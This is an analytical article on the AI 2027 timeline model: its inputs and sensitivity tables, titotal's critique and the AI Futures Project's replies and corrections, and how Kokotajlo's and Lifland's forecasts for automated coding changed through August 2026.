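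Few of these numbers come from data. For work without automatic tests, Lifland first guessed that an AI would be set back by 1 to 18 months if it could no longer choose its best-scoring attempt. He multiplied this by 2 to 10, since real projects lack much more than a score. He then kept only 10% to 50% of the result, because an AI that had got this far would already have dealt with most of the problem. OpenAI's model o3-mini combined the ranges into 0.8 to 45 months, which seemed about right to him. FutureSearch was more pessimistic, partly because an AI without clear feedback would have to weigh the vague and changing goals of dozens of people with a stake in the work.

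The simulation adds the gaps together and applies the intermediate speedups, starting from AI that makes algorithmic research 5% to 60% faster. Large gaps tend to occur together in the simulation. It also halves the growth of computing power from 2029, when companies may no longer be able to raise spending so quickly, and slows the growth of the human research workforce at about the same time.

In Lifland's central case, an AI scores 1.5 on RE-Bench in early 2027. The speedups shorten the gaps from a total of 42.5 months to about 22, so the superhuman coder arrives in autumn 2028. His median from the full simulation was December 2028.

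### The inputs that moved the date

The next table shows Lifland's central case for the first method, recalculated with one input changed at a time. Most ranges are his 80% intervals. The calculation leaves out the slowdown from 2029, which would lengthen the longest waits. Using central values is reasonable here because the AI Futures Project found that they give almost the same date as the median of the full simulation.

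| Input and range | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Central case | 39 months | 20 months |
| First doubling time, 2.5 to 9 months | 22–78 | 12–40 |
| Final speed of algorithmic research, 40 to 2.5 times | 26–57 | 13–30 |
| No speedups at all | 76 | 40 |
| Time to become fast and cheap enough, 0.5 to 30 months | 37–53 | 18–34 |
| Threshold, 1 month to 1,200 years | 23–56 | 16–22 |
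| Shrinkage fraction, 0.15 to 0.05 | not used | 15–28 |
| Starting horizon, 45 to 5 minutes | 36–43 | 19–21 |

The first doubling time has the largest effect on the forecast date, followed by how much AI speeds up research. Switching from a constant doubling time to the 10% rule halves the forecast time to reach the threshold. On the hyperbolic curve, the threshold has little effect on the date, even though its interval spans a factor of more than ten thousand. A threefold error in the starting horizon changes the date by a month.

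The starting horizon is the only input in the table that METR had measured directly, though its error bars were wide. The available data on the doubling time were consistent with anything from 2.5 to 7 months. The shrinkage fraction and the final speed of research were judgments about systems that did not exist yet, and together they account for most of the difference between a superhuman coder at the end of 2026 and one in 2031.

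In Lifland's first revision, in May 2025, making the shrinkage fraction uncertain moved the median of the time-horizon method by only one month, because higher and lower values largely offset each other. Improving how the model handled diminishing returns in software research delayed the median by 13 months.

In the benchmarks-and-gaps method, the speedups matter even more than the growth curve. When titotal ran Lifland's version without the speedups, the most likely year hardly changed, but the median moved four years later. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the successor to both methods, puts full automation of coding three to five years later than those methods did, largely because it assumes smaller speedups before that point.

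## titotal's critique of the AI 2027 model and the authors' replies

In June 2025, titotal, a computational physicist, published a critique of the AI 2027 timeline model that was almost as long as the authors' own description of it. He had meant to ignore the forecast and wait for it to fail, but the *AI 2027* website had drawn almost a million visitors within weeks, and he had seen people base life decisions on the story. He thought a model used for such decisions needed either a strong theoretical justification or a record of matching existing data, and he concluded that this one had neither.

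Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before titotal published it. The AI Futures Project replied briefly at the time and in detail in late 2025. It accepted several technical points but disagreed that the model was bad. It also moved further from titotal on the most disputed assumption, saying it should have given superexponential growth in time horizons a higher probability than the original 45%.

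### Recent speedups and release delays

Both sides accept that AI systems could speed up AI research. They disagree about the 10% rule, which makes time horizons grow superexponentially even before any such speedup. Two of the authors' four reasons for the rule were based on recent history.

The AI Futures Project based its case for superexponential growth partly on the shorter doubling time that METR had measured since 2024. titotal objected that a recent speedup is weak evidence for any particular superexponential curve, because progress might have moved to a faster exponential. METR had warned that training models to act as agents could have given a one-time boost, after which growth would slow. The AI Futures Project later agreed that the speedup was not strong evidence and said that it relied more on theoretical arguments.

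One or two models can settle little about the doubling time, as GPT-5 shows. Its 80% horizon was 26 minutes, up from 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to the AI Futures Project, that implies a doubling time of about seven months if counted from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but about four months if counted from April 2025, when the simulation started.

The other historical reason was that companies had begun to release models sooner after training them. OpenAI had reportedly finished the main training of GPT-4 seven months before releasing it, whereas xAI released Grok 3 about a month after training it. The authors thought that adjusting for this would make the trend look more superexponential.

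titotal pointed out that it does the opposite. Suppose two models come out 12 months apart, the first after a delay of seven months and the second after one month. Their developers finished them 18 months apart. If the horizon grew eightfold between them, it doubled every four months by release date but only every six months by completion date. A recent fall in delays would therefore make recent progress look faster than it was. The correction is itself doubtful, since METR tested the released models and GPT-4 probably improved during its seven months of waiting. Either way, the argument gives no support to the 10% rule, and the authors withdrew it.

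### Whether longer tasks need fewer new skills

The authors' main argument was that later doublings of the horizon should require less progress than earlier ones, because longer tasks add few new skills. Elsewhere in *AI 2027*, they guessed that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one hour to one week. Each step is between five and six doublings, so the guess roughly matches the 10% rule.

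titotal doubted this even for people. An amateur can do many one-week jobs by following tutorials and copying code, but a one-year job needs someone with years of experience. He thought the difference would be greater for language models, which learn from very large numbers of examples, because far more examples exist of short tasks than of long ones. He wanted the authors to find a way of measuring difficulty and show that it fell by 10% with each doubling.

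In its reply, the AI Futures Project divided the skills a task requires into specialised knowledge and what it called long-horizon agency, the ability to make plans, break work into parts, notice mistakes and change course. Knowledge matters most for very short tasks. Long projects require the same planning skills at every level, first for the whole project, then for its parts and their subparts. An AI that gets better at planning should therefore improve on many long tasks at once, which would shorten the doubling time at long horizons.

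This argument is more developed than the original, but its numbers still come from intuition. Lifland estimated how hard various increases in the horizon would be, without first working out what his answers implied for the curve. His estimates made each doubling 7% easier than the last between tasks of hours and tasks of weeks, and 30% easier between weeks and years. The AI Futures Project concluded that its curve accelerates too much at short horizons relative to long ones, and did not regard the estimates as strong evidence.

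Those estimates make little difference to the forecast. Suppose the horizon starts at 15 minutes with a first doubling time of 4.5 months, each doubling is 7% shorter than the last until the horizon reaches a working week, and each is 30% shorter after that. The singularity then comes after 35 months, instead of 45 under the 10% rule. But the horizon also reaches Lifland's ten-year threshold after 35 months, which is only two months sooner than under the 10% rule.

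The argument is least convincing at the longest horizons. Under the 10% rule, the horizon grows from 1,000 working years to 10,000 in about five weeks, even without speedup from AI assistance. That is shorter than the training run for a new leading model, and companies could add little computing power or training data in that time. A few improvements in planning might explain the jump, but the authors have no evidence that they would. The model stops at the superhuman coder, long before this point, so the objection weakens the case for the singularity more than for the forecast date.

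### What an infinite time horizon would mean

The remaining argument, from Kwa and colleagues, was that an AI able to do every task a human expert can would have an infinite time horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. The authors did not fully endorse this argument in the original forecast. They noted that if an AI's success rate keeps falling as tasks get longer, its horizon could become extremely long without becoming infinite.

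titotal found the idea of an infinite horizon unreasonable. A task with a horizon of a thousand years is one that would take an immortal computer science graduate a thousand years to complete, and he at first wrote that an AI able to do such tasks reliably would be a superintelligence. He later withdrew that remark, because some existing software already contains a thousand person-years of work. But he still doubted that horizons should shoot to infinity, given how much a person could achieve in an unimaginably long time.

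The AI Futures Project attributes the disagreement partly to two different ideas of what a horizon measures. If it measures a task's inherent difficulty, for example by the number of steps, then an infinite horizon sounds absurd, since some tasks will be too hard for any system. But METR's horizon measures how long a task takes people, so to have an infinite horizon an AI needs only to succeed at whatever people can do, however long it takes them. The group also requires the AI to work at least as fast as a person and to use no more than its share of computing power, which METR does not require.

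With those conditions, the AI Futures Project sees three possibilities for an AI much better than people at long-term planning:

- Its success rate rises with the length of the task, because longer tasks also allow it more time and computing power.
- Its success rate falls with length but levels off above 80%.
- Its success rate eventually drops below 80%, though only for extremely long tasks.

The 80% horizon is infinite in the first two cases and finite in the third. The group considers an infinite horizon substantially more likely.

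Lifland supported this with a thought experiment about human programmers who work 100 times as fast as normal. If they always performed in the same way, they would finish every task in time and have an infinite horizon. If luck plays a part, they might still have time for 100 attempts. When each attempt has an independent probability p of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^100

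This is above 80% whenever p is at least 1.6%. With a millionfold speedup, p could be as low as 1.6 in a million. The calculation assumes that the programmers can tell which attempt succeeded, which is reasonable for software with automatic tests but much less so for long projects with vague goals. Independent attempts also cannot fix a mistake that everyone makes every time.

Even if a future AI did have an infinite horizon, the argument would establish only that the horizon becomes infinite at some point, not when acceleration begins. For example, a horizon could double every seven months and also be divided by the share of time left until a singularity 15 years away. Halfway there, the division would have added only one doubling to the roughly 13 ordinary ones. A year before the end, it would have added about four to the ordinary 24. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that growth might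 stay close to exponential until near the end, and it presents an earlier acceleration only as its best guess.

It is also unclear how much an infinite time horizon would imply about an AI's intelligence. Ord compares it to a coordinate singularity in physics, an infinity produced by the choice of measure. The first mathematical description of a black hole had a singularity at the event horizon, the black hole's outer boundary, and physicists took decades to establish that different coordinates remove it. The singularity at the centre remains in any coordinates.

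Steady improvement in reliability can produce the same kind of infinity. Suppose a system makes ten errors in every 1,000 hours of work, and developers eliminate one each month. The average time between errors is 100 hours at first, 200 hours after five months, 1,000 hours after nine months and infinite after ten. This is an exact hyperbola with q = 1, even though the error rate fell by the same amount every month. The time horizon behaves similarly if longer tasks are harder only because they offer more chances to make an error that the system cannot correct.

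Ord thinks an infinite horizon means only perfect reliability on tasks like METR's. Other systems might still solve much harder problems of the same kind, or solve them with much less computing power. Because the horizon measures duration rather than speed, he thinks its growth is unlikely to rapidly shorten each round of AI development.

An infinite 80% horizon doesn't strictly require perfect reliability, since a system could fail one task in ten at every length and still have one. But the narrowness of the tasks is a serious problem for the AI 2027 model. Lifland tried to allow for the gap between METR's tasks and real work by setting his threshold at ten years, but on a hyperbola this adds very little time to the forecast. If METR's tasks leave out something essential, such as judging which results to trust, no threshold on this measure can make up for it.

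### The starting horizon

titotal's most memorable objection was the nanosecond test, in which a far lower starting horizon left the date of the singularity unchanged. The AI Futures Project's reply, that the first doubling time should then be longer, follows from its arguments for acceleration, which tie the doubling time to what AI systems can do, and not to the calendar. Less capable systems should therefore start further back on the same curve, where doublings take longer.

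With the correction, the singularity is about 163 years away. If each of the 36 doublings between 15 nanoseconds and 15 minutes is 10% shorter than the one before, the first must take 16 years for the doubling time to fall to 4.5 months by the 15-minute mark. The nanosecond test therefore shows that the code allows combinations of inputs that make no sense together, but not that the 10% rule is absurd.

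If the doubling time depends on the horizon, as the authors reply, the same curve should also describe the years before 2025, when horizons were shorter. They can then no longer treat acceleration as something that may begin only now, so it is fair to test their rule against METR's past measurements.

### Running the model backwards

The authors had not run this test before publishing, but titotal did, using a backcast that ran the simulation in reverse from 2025. In Jurkovic's central case, the overall pace of AI progress in 2022 came out at about 0.6 times the 2024 pace, which made progress in early 2025 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic had estimated in the forecast that chatbots and coding assistants had made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster.

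The problem was the formula for the speed of research. When run backwards from 1.1, it soon gives values below 1, which would mean that early AI assistants had slowed research down. titotal calculated that the formula would give 1 for 2022 and 1.1 for 2025 only if the final speed for the superhuman coder were 1.17, rather than the 5.5 Jurkovic had assumed.

The AI Futures Project traced this to the interpolation error that also made its forecast about nine months too early. With the corrected formula, the speed can never fall below 1. To check the formula, the group collected six people's estimates of how much past models had sped up research, and the corrected backcast matched them fairly well. All six had either helped write the forecasts or worked with the group as researchers. The check shows that the model now matches its makers' beliefs, which it previously did not, but nobody had measured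 the true speedups.

The time horizon is a better test because METR has measured it. titotal found that the published model's superexponential curve did not match METR's historical data at all and that its "exponential" curve matched only loosely. The table extends Jurkovic's central case backwards from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to show when the 80% horizon would have been two seconds. METR measured that horizon for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

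| Doubling times | Published formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter each time | early 2016 | mid-2019 |
| Constant | late 2020 | late 2021 |

Correcting the error moves the superexponential curve from four years too early to about one year too early. The constant-doubling case fits worse after the correction, because the error had happened to offset a doubling time shorter than the historical one. The AI Futures Project reports the same pattern in its own backcasts and admits that the superexponential curve matched well partly by luck.

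The group gives less weight to models before GPT-3.5, since METR measured them on a separate set of very short tasks. It also argues that a forecast need not reproduce the distant past if the trend has since changed. This argument is a fair defence of the constant-doubling case, which assumed that the faster pace since 2024 would last, but a weaker one of the superexponential case, for the reason the group gave in its reply about nanoseconds. The objection was correct about the model the public saw, and the correction resolves most of it.

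### Inputs without a range

titotal found it hard to understand why the authors had given no range for the shrinkage fraction, one of the most influential numbers in the model, and had not explained how they chose 10%. The AI Futures Project admits that it had spent little time comparing possible curves and had picked a simple one.

The range that Lifland added in May 2025 hardly moved the median, but the objection was still sound, because the spread of dates can widen without moving the median. The AI Futures Project conceded less about the starting horizon, saying that a range would barely affect the result. This is true, but mainly because the starting horizon has little effect on a hyperbolic forecast.

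In a related complaint, titotal argued that the model had too many parameters for the evidence. METR's original series had 11 data points, and its researchers had declined to fit anything more complicated than an exponential to them. By titotal's count, the full equation for the time-horizon method has nine parameters, and the second method adds about five more. Even so, the model leaves out regulation, investment and the supply of data. The AI Futures Project replied that without the extra parameters it would have had to adjust the result for the same factors by intuition, and that including them in the model at least lets others see the adjustments.

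Each side is right about a different use of a model. Someone trying to learn the shape of the trend from 11 points can estimate two or three parameters at most. But a simulation can also show what a forecaster's existing opinions about nine quantities imply together. The authors were mostly using theirs this way, though a reader who saw METR's data plotted beside the forecast could easily think they had inferred the trend from the data.

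### The graph the model had not produced

A graph on the *AI 2027* website made that misunderstanding more likely. It showed METR's measurements with a steep curve running through them into the future, to explain why the story put the superhuman coder in early 2027. Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo, two of the story's authors, later shared versions of the graph with new models added. Alexander wrote that OpenAI's latest results supported one of the group's predictions. Kokotajlo called the new data consistent with the group's superexponential forecast, though he thought it was far too early to be sure.

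When titotal asked, Lifland confirmed that the timeline model had not produced the curve, which was meant to give a rough idea of the forecast. The caption said that each doubling was 15% easier than the last, but the model used 10%. The curve did not follow the caption either. It took about a year and a half to go from 8 to 16 seconds and about a year to go from 16 to 30, a reduction of a third rather than 15%. The original version of the graph also showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, which made the curve appear to fit the data better.

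The AI Futures Project later traced this to its code, which made progress 15% easier each time the logarithm of the horizon doubled. That happens only a few times between eight seconds and several years. The group apologised for the error and for using a curve that didn't come from the model. Lifland had planned to replace that curve but ran out of time before the launch.

The AI Futures Project says that the curve was too demanding, because it predicted longer horizons for 2025 than a typical model run that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027. The new results would have looked like stronger evidence for an early date if compared with such a run, so the group believes that it understated its case. The group therefore did not choose a flattering curve, but the comparison still does not test the model, because the model did not produce the curve. The group also accepts that the new results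 were minor evidence, and mostly about how fast horizons were doubling rather than whether the doubling time was shrinking.

### The RE-Bench curve

The AI 2027 authors could answer criticism of the time-horizon method by pointing out that they preferred the benchmarks-and-gaps method, which depends less on the 10% rule. titotal thought the benchmarks-and-gaps method was in many ways worse. It begins by fitting a logistic curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation never uses that curve.

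Titotal also questioned the logistic fit. The data cannot show where a logistic curve will level off until growth has clearly begun to slow. When he estimated the ceiling from the data, the result implied that AI systems were already close to their maximum score. He did not believe this result, and it is very unlikely to be right, since the best human experts score far higher. The authors had instead assumed a ceiling of about 2. They reported that changing it had little effect, but they had tried only values from 1.75 to 2.25, all above the target score of 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI systems would never reach the target.

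The fitted curve gave an 80% interval from early 2026 to early 2027 for reaching the target. Jurkovic's own distribution peaked before that interval, in the second half of 2025. titotal at first accused the forecasters of leaving these personal estimates out of their description, then found them in a table and apologised. He maintained that a reader would still think the simulation used the curve.

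The AI Futures Project defended both the assumed ceiling and the personal adjustments. Lifland, for example, thought the curve alone expressed too little uncertainty. The project has since reworded the description to say that the curve informed but did not determine the estimates. It conceded the larger point, agreeing that the RE-Bench step had no real purpose and that the team had left it in for lack of time.

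Starting the simulation at a future date caused other inconsistencies. The authors assumed a doubling time of 3 months once AI systems had solved RE-Bench, partly because doubling times might have shrunk by then, but they used the same figure in the runs where doubling times are constant. In Lifland's central case, the horizon would take about 22 months to grow from 15 minutes to 2.7 hours. That is only three and a half doublings, or one every six months or so. The doubling time would then suddenly drop to three months. titotal remarked that AI progress seemed to freeze and then start again.

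Most of the freeze comes from a difference in definitions that the original description had not mentioned. The AI Futures Project explained that the 2.7 hours is how long top experts need, and that they work faster than the people METR timed, so the equivalent on METR's scale is perhaps five times as long. With that adjustment, the horizon doubles about every four months before RE-Bench is solved, which is much closer to the pace afterwards. The group had no answer for another inconsistency, in which one of its gap estimates assumed a doubling time of 3 months at a point where, under the 10% rule, it would already have fallen to little more than 1 month.

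### Different curves through the same history

The critique's strongest evidence against relying on the 10% rule is a pair of curves fitted to METR's 80% horizons. One has the same form as the authors' curve, without the speedups from AI. The other is an exponential with a squared term added to its exponent, so its doubling time keeps shrinking but the horizon never becomes infinite at a finite date. Both have three adjustable parameters, and titotal found that they fit the data about equally well. By 2030, the first curve gives an infinite horizon and the second gives a horizon of a few months.

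The first fit's best values are a doubling time of 4.6 months and a shrinkage fraction of 8.4%, close to the 4.5 months and 10% that the authors had chosen largely by judgement. Their superexponential curve therefore described the past reasonably well before they added the faulty speedups. But the second curve shows that describing the past well proves little about the future.

titotal then drew six curves, each with a story that makes it sound plausible. He endorsed none of them and did not consider them equally likely. The table shows when each would reach the two forecasters' thresholds for a superhuman coder.

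| Story | Jurkovic's threshold (1.5 months) | Lifland's threshold (10 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling is 20% shorter than the last; early models do not count | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| The AI 2027 model with Jurkovic's central values | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The faster pace since 2024 continues unchanged | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth accelerates gently, as in the curve with the squared term | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
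| METR's long-run exponential continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off at a horizon of 10 hours | never | never |

The ten-hour ceiling in the last row is arbitrary. Some of the other stories also require ignoring part of the data, usually the earliest or latest models. Plausible excuses for this are easy to find, so fitting the remaining points well is not much of an achievement.

The AI Futures Project agreed with this part of the critique and wrote that it would have fit on its own blog. It replied that forecasters should write out more such scenarios in detail. It had run a contest to encourage them, and titotal had contributed a story about a future full of mediocre AI, which he said was not a forecast.

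The six curves undermine the 45% probability assigned to one superexponential curve, if that number is supposed to come from the data. They do not refute the authors' forecast, which also gave some probability to slower growth and to dates after 2050. The AI Futures Project now says that the 45% does not come from the data. It considers METR's measurements weak evidence both for and against superexponential growth, and bases the number on the arguments about planning skills and infinite horizons. Anyone who finds those arguments unpersuasive has little reason to accept the number.

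### Whether to publish a weak model

The AI Futures Project, which had offered rewards for finding mistakes, paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. Fixing everything the two had found, along with a few smaller changes, moved Lifland's median for the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The interpolation error, the only outright mistake from titotal's list in that calculation, accounts for nine months of the 27-month delay.

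The group considers corrections of this size normal in a young field. It cites an earlier model by Davidson, which inspired parts of the group's own model. Correcting some key inputs to Davidson's model moved its median for transformative AI from around 2040 to around 2030. This is a good reason not to single out the AI 2027 model, but also a reason to put little trust in the exact year any such model produces.

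titotal does not object to rough models as an intellectual exercise. He objects to presenting them as rigorous research, attaching them to a gripping story and promoting the result widely. He declined to offer a forecast of his own, because he expected it to be just as shaky and to encourage false confidence. His advice was to choose plans that work under extreme uncertainty about AI and to avoid actions that would backfire badly if the forecast were wrong.

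The AI Futures Project replied that people cannot avoid relying on some forecast. Law school, for example, has a large cost now and benefits spread over decades, so someone who ignores advanced AI when deciding whether to go is in effect assuming that it is far away. The group argued that a model with weak foundations can still be better than intuition alone, and it believed its own was among the best available. It compared the work to military exercises about an invasion of Taiwan, which cannot predict how a war would go but leave the participants better prepared.

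It also found the advice about extreme uncertainty hard to apply without numbers, because a plan that is sensible at one probability may be reckless at another. If advanced AI were equally likely to arrive in any of the next thousand years, the chance of it arriving within five years would be 0.5%, and most people could ignore it. If extreme uncertainty instead means giving some weight to the researchers at AI companies who expect it soon, the chance is many times higher.

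Some commentators admired the critique but thought titotal was judging the forecast by the standards of physics, which no forecast about people and companies can meet. In their view, the errors he found changed the probability of a superhuman coder by 2027 but did not refute the basic picture, in which AI speeds up research and it eventually becomes easier to extend the length of tasks AI can do. They would have kept something like the simpler time-horizon method, with more uncertainty about when acceleration begins and how strong it is, and used the detailed list of gaps only to inform their judgement. They also wanted to examine more closely whether the 10% rule and the research speedups partly double-count the same acceleration.

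Others defended acting on a flawed model because doing nothing also relies on a guess about when advanced AI will arrive. A student who leaves university to work on AI safety may lose some years if advanced AI takes decades, but can usually return to another career. If it arrives in three years, a student who waited for better evidence could have no influence at all. For governments, the best plans for three years and for thirty may have little in common, and a compromise may do badly in both cases, so even rough evidence about the odds is useful. But acting on a flawed model also has a risk, since officials who hear a false alarm may ignore the next warning.

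These arguments justify using uncertain forecasts, but they don't establish how much a particular model should change anyone's mind. If its authors choose the most influential inputs by intuition, the output mostly reflects what they already believed, worked out consistently. That can be useful to someone who trusts their judgement, but it should not count as independent evidence for it. Detailed code and graphs make it easy to mistake the output for such evidence.

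The authors had warned readers on the website that predicting superhuman AI was an impossible task, but the timeline forecast itself had no such explicit warning. After the critique, the AI Futures Project added a statement that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement and is highly uncertain. In November 2025, it added another clarifying that its median dates had been later than 2027. Publishing the model was clearly useful, whatever the model's quality, because titotal could run the code backwards and expose an error that the authors had missed.

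## The authors' later models and the record since April 2025

Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts later by about three years between April 2025 and January 2026, then earlier by a year and a half in April 2026. The table shows their median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The dates up to January 2026 come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

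| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | The original timeline model |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 | Lifland: corrections to the model, and a METR trial |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Slower progress than in *AI 2027*; early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The finished AI Futures Model |
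| April 2026 | mid-2029 | mid-2033 | Faster growth in time horizons |

These shifts are small compared with earlier ones. In 2021, Lifland's median was 2060. Several newspapers overstated the change after *AI 2027* by comparing the most likely year in the old forecast, 2027, with the new medians.

### May 2025: acceleration that may begin later

Lifland's first revision drew the shrinkage fraction from a range instead of fixing it at 0.1. It also allowed the time horizon to grow exponentially for a while before its doubling times began to shrink.

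A late start to the 10% rule matters more than the new range. With a first doubling time of 4.5 months and no speedups from AI, the horizon grows from 15 minutes to Lifland's ten-year threshold in 37 months if the rule applies from the beginning. If the rule applies only once the horizon has reached a working month, the growth takes 65 months, not much less than the 73 months of a pure exponential.

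titotal thought the revision answered some of his objections but not most of them, and the delayed start was among the things he still objected to. A curve that is exponential up to today and hyperbolic afterwards fits the past exactly as well as an exponential does, so no past measurement can count against it. That removes the problem of the poor backcast, but it also removes any support the hyperbola could have had from METR's data. The starting point of the acceleration becomes one more number for the forecaster to choose.

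The notice on Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast page described the revised timelines as noticeably but not greatly longer. With the corrections that followed, Lifland's estimates were about two years later. Most of that shift came from the model's structure and code, specifically diminishing returns in software research and the interpolation error. Lifland also cites a randomised trial by METR in which open-source programmers took longer to complete tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools.

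### December 2025: a singularity in effective compute

The AI Futures Model, which replaced both earlier methods, still extrapolates METR's 80% time horizon, but now as a function of effective compute instead of directly by date. Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software.

The horizon's first doubling takes τ orders of magnitude of effective compute, the next takes dτ, the one after that d²τ, and so on. If d is below 1, the doublings get easier, and together they take

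τ/(1 − d)

orders of magnitude. This is the 10% rule again, with 1 − d as the shrinkage fraction. Lifland's median for d is 0.92, AI Futures Project reports, so the horizon becomes infinite after 12.5 times as many orders of magnitude of effective compute as the next doubling needs.

The horizon therefore still has a singularity, but it occurs at a particular level of effective compute rather than on a fixed date. If effective compute kept growing at a constant pace and the next doubling of the horizon took 5.5 months, the horizon would become infinite after 69 months, compared with 45 in the original model. It would happen later if companies ran short of chips, money or researchers, and sooner if AI sped up research.

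The model uses the horizon only up to a milestone called the automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. This is somewhat easier than the superhuman coder, which also had to be much faster and cheaper. Kokotajlo reports that replacing superexponential growth in the horizon with exponential growth, with his other parameters unchanged, moves the automated coder from 2029 to 2034. If the exponential horizon doubles every four months, the date is 2030.

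He was unsure how to read the faster growth since 2024. He thought it unlikely to be the upturn that a hyperbola predicts a year or two before the singularity, because other benchmarks had also sped up and nobody expected those to follow a hyperbola. He favored the explanation that companies had rapidly increased their spending on reinforcement learning and could not keep doing so at the same rate. In December he thought it more likely than not that growth would slow within a year or two.

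### Feedback after coding is automated

Once AI does all the coding, faster coding helps less and less because the company has limited computing power for experiments. Further acceleration has to come mainly from what the AI Futures Project calls research taste, the ability to choose good research directions and learn from experiments.

The group asks what would happen if only research taste improved, with no additional computing power or coding ability. Let b be the length of each doubling of research speed divided by the length of the one before. If b is below 1, growth is hyperbolic with a shrinkage fraction of 1 − b, so at b = 0.7 the singularity comes after 3.3 times the first doubling time. The growth models of AI research lead to the same quantity. In those models the speed of research rises as A^λ, which gives

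b = 2^(1/r − 1)

where r is the returns ratio. The model of what follows a superhuman coder that accompanied *AI 2027* used an r of 2.77 at one point and 1.56 at another, so b was between 0.64 and 0.78. In the new model's median case b is about 1.2, which corresponds to an r of 0.79. Each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, and research taste alone produces no singularity.

The simulations vary widely around that median. Successive doublings get shorter in 38% of them, and in 17% they shorten at least as quickly as in the older model. That 17% share rises to 35% among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, partly because the group assumed that fast progress in coding and fast progress in research taste tend to go together. Even in these runs, capability stays finite because it levels off as it approaches the full model's ceiling on intelligence.

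The drop in r comes mostly from a judgement about how quickly AI systems acquire research taste, the skill of choosing experiments. The group based this judgement on how fast AI systems had moved through the range of human ability on other measures. That gives it some basis in data, but nobody knows whether research taste resembles those other skills.

### Where five years of delay came from

With median parameters and superexponential growth, the original time-horizon method predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027. The new model, with its own median parameters, predicts one in December 2031. The AI Futures Project breaks down the difference roughly as follows.

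| Change | Delay in years | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizons grew more slowly than predicted in 2025 | 0.6 | Data |
| Other parameter estimates | 0.4 | Parameters |
| AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder | 2 | Structure, and a programming error |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 | Input projections |
| Software progress also depends on compute for experiments | 1 | Structure |

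Measurements made after publication account for little more than a tenth of the delay. Most of the rest comes from assumptions that a reviewer could have challenged in April 2025. For instance, the old model implied that if AI permanently doubled the pace of research, software would permanently improve twice as fast. The group had assumed, without realising it, that ideas never get harder to find, which corresponds to β = 0 in the growth models.

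Both forecasters combined the model's output with their own judgment. Lifland's version of the model gave late 2030 for the automated coder, but he moved his own median to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible training data shortage. (The group later gave this median as early 2032.) His 80% interval ran from mid-2027 to 2085. He had made the same kind of adjustment in April 2025, and he now thinks the adjusted figure was better than the model's. Kokotajlo intuitively expected earlier dates than the model gave, but he mostly deferred to it.

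### April 2026: faster data

Three months later, both forecasts moved back toward earlier dates. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030.

This time the structure of the model stayed the same. The group switched to METR's enlarged task suite and added Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizons continued the fast trend since 2024. Kokotajlo then reduced the estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland reduced it to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon required of an automated coder from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

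Changes in the doubling time explain much of the forecasts' movement in both directions. It was 4.5 months in the original forecast, 5.5 in December 2025 and 4 to 4.5 in April 2026. On a hyperbola, the whole wait is proportional to the doubling time, so going from 5.5 months to 4 shortens the wait by 27%. Lowering the threshold from three years to one removes fewer than two doublings, which would have been among the shortest.

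A rough calculation shows how much the forecast date still depends on the shape of the curve. METR's best 80% horizon that spring was just over three hours, 9.3 doublings short of a working year. If every doubling takes four months, the horizon will reach a working year in about May 2029. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 8% less time than the one before, as with Lifland's d of 0.92, it will do so in about July 2028. An automated coder by mid-2028 therefore requires either this kind of acceleration or substantial help from AI that speeds up research.

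The AI Futures Project attributes the two-year gap between the forecasters chiefly to intuition. To Kokotajlo, recent progress in coding agents seems to lead to an automated coder in 2027 or 2028, while Lifland feels it will take longer.

Outside estimates from early 2026 were closer to Lifland's. Thomas Kwa, the lead author of METR's original study, built a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) says the model forecasts near-full automation of AI research, and METR gives its result as 99% automation in about 2032. Responding to the AI Futures Project update, another forecaster predicted full automation of AI research in early 2031, then reconsidered and chose slightly later dates. The rough agreement among these forecasts is only limited evidence that they are right, because they all draw on much the same METR series and Kwa's model is based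 on the AI Futures Model.

### August 2026: replacing the time horizon

In August the group reduced its dependence on the hyperbola. AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists two serious weaknesses of forecasting from the time horizon: nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagree strongly about how superexponential the horizon's growth should be. The group therefore added two other ways of estimating when coding will be automated.

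Its preferred model uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. In the simple version, the gain (uplift minus 1) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates a present uplift of 2, a gain that doubles every 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. The gain therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table varies his inputs, with time counted from August 2026.

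| Present uplift | Doubling time of the gain | Uplift needed | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
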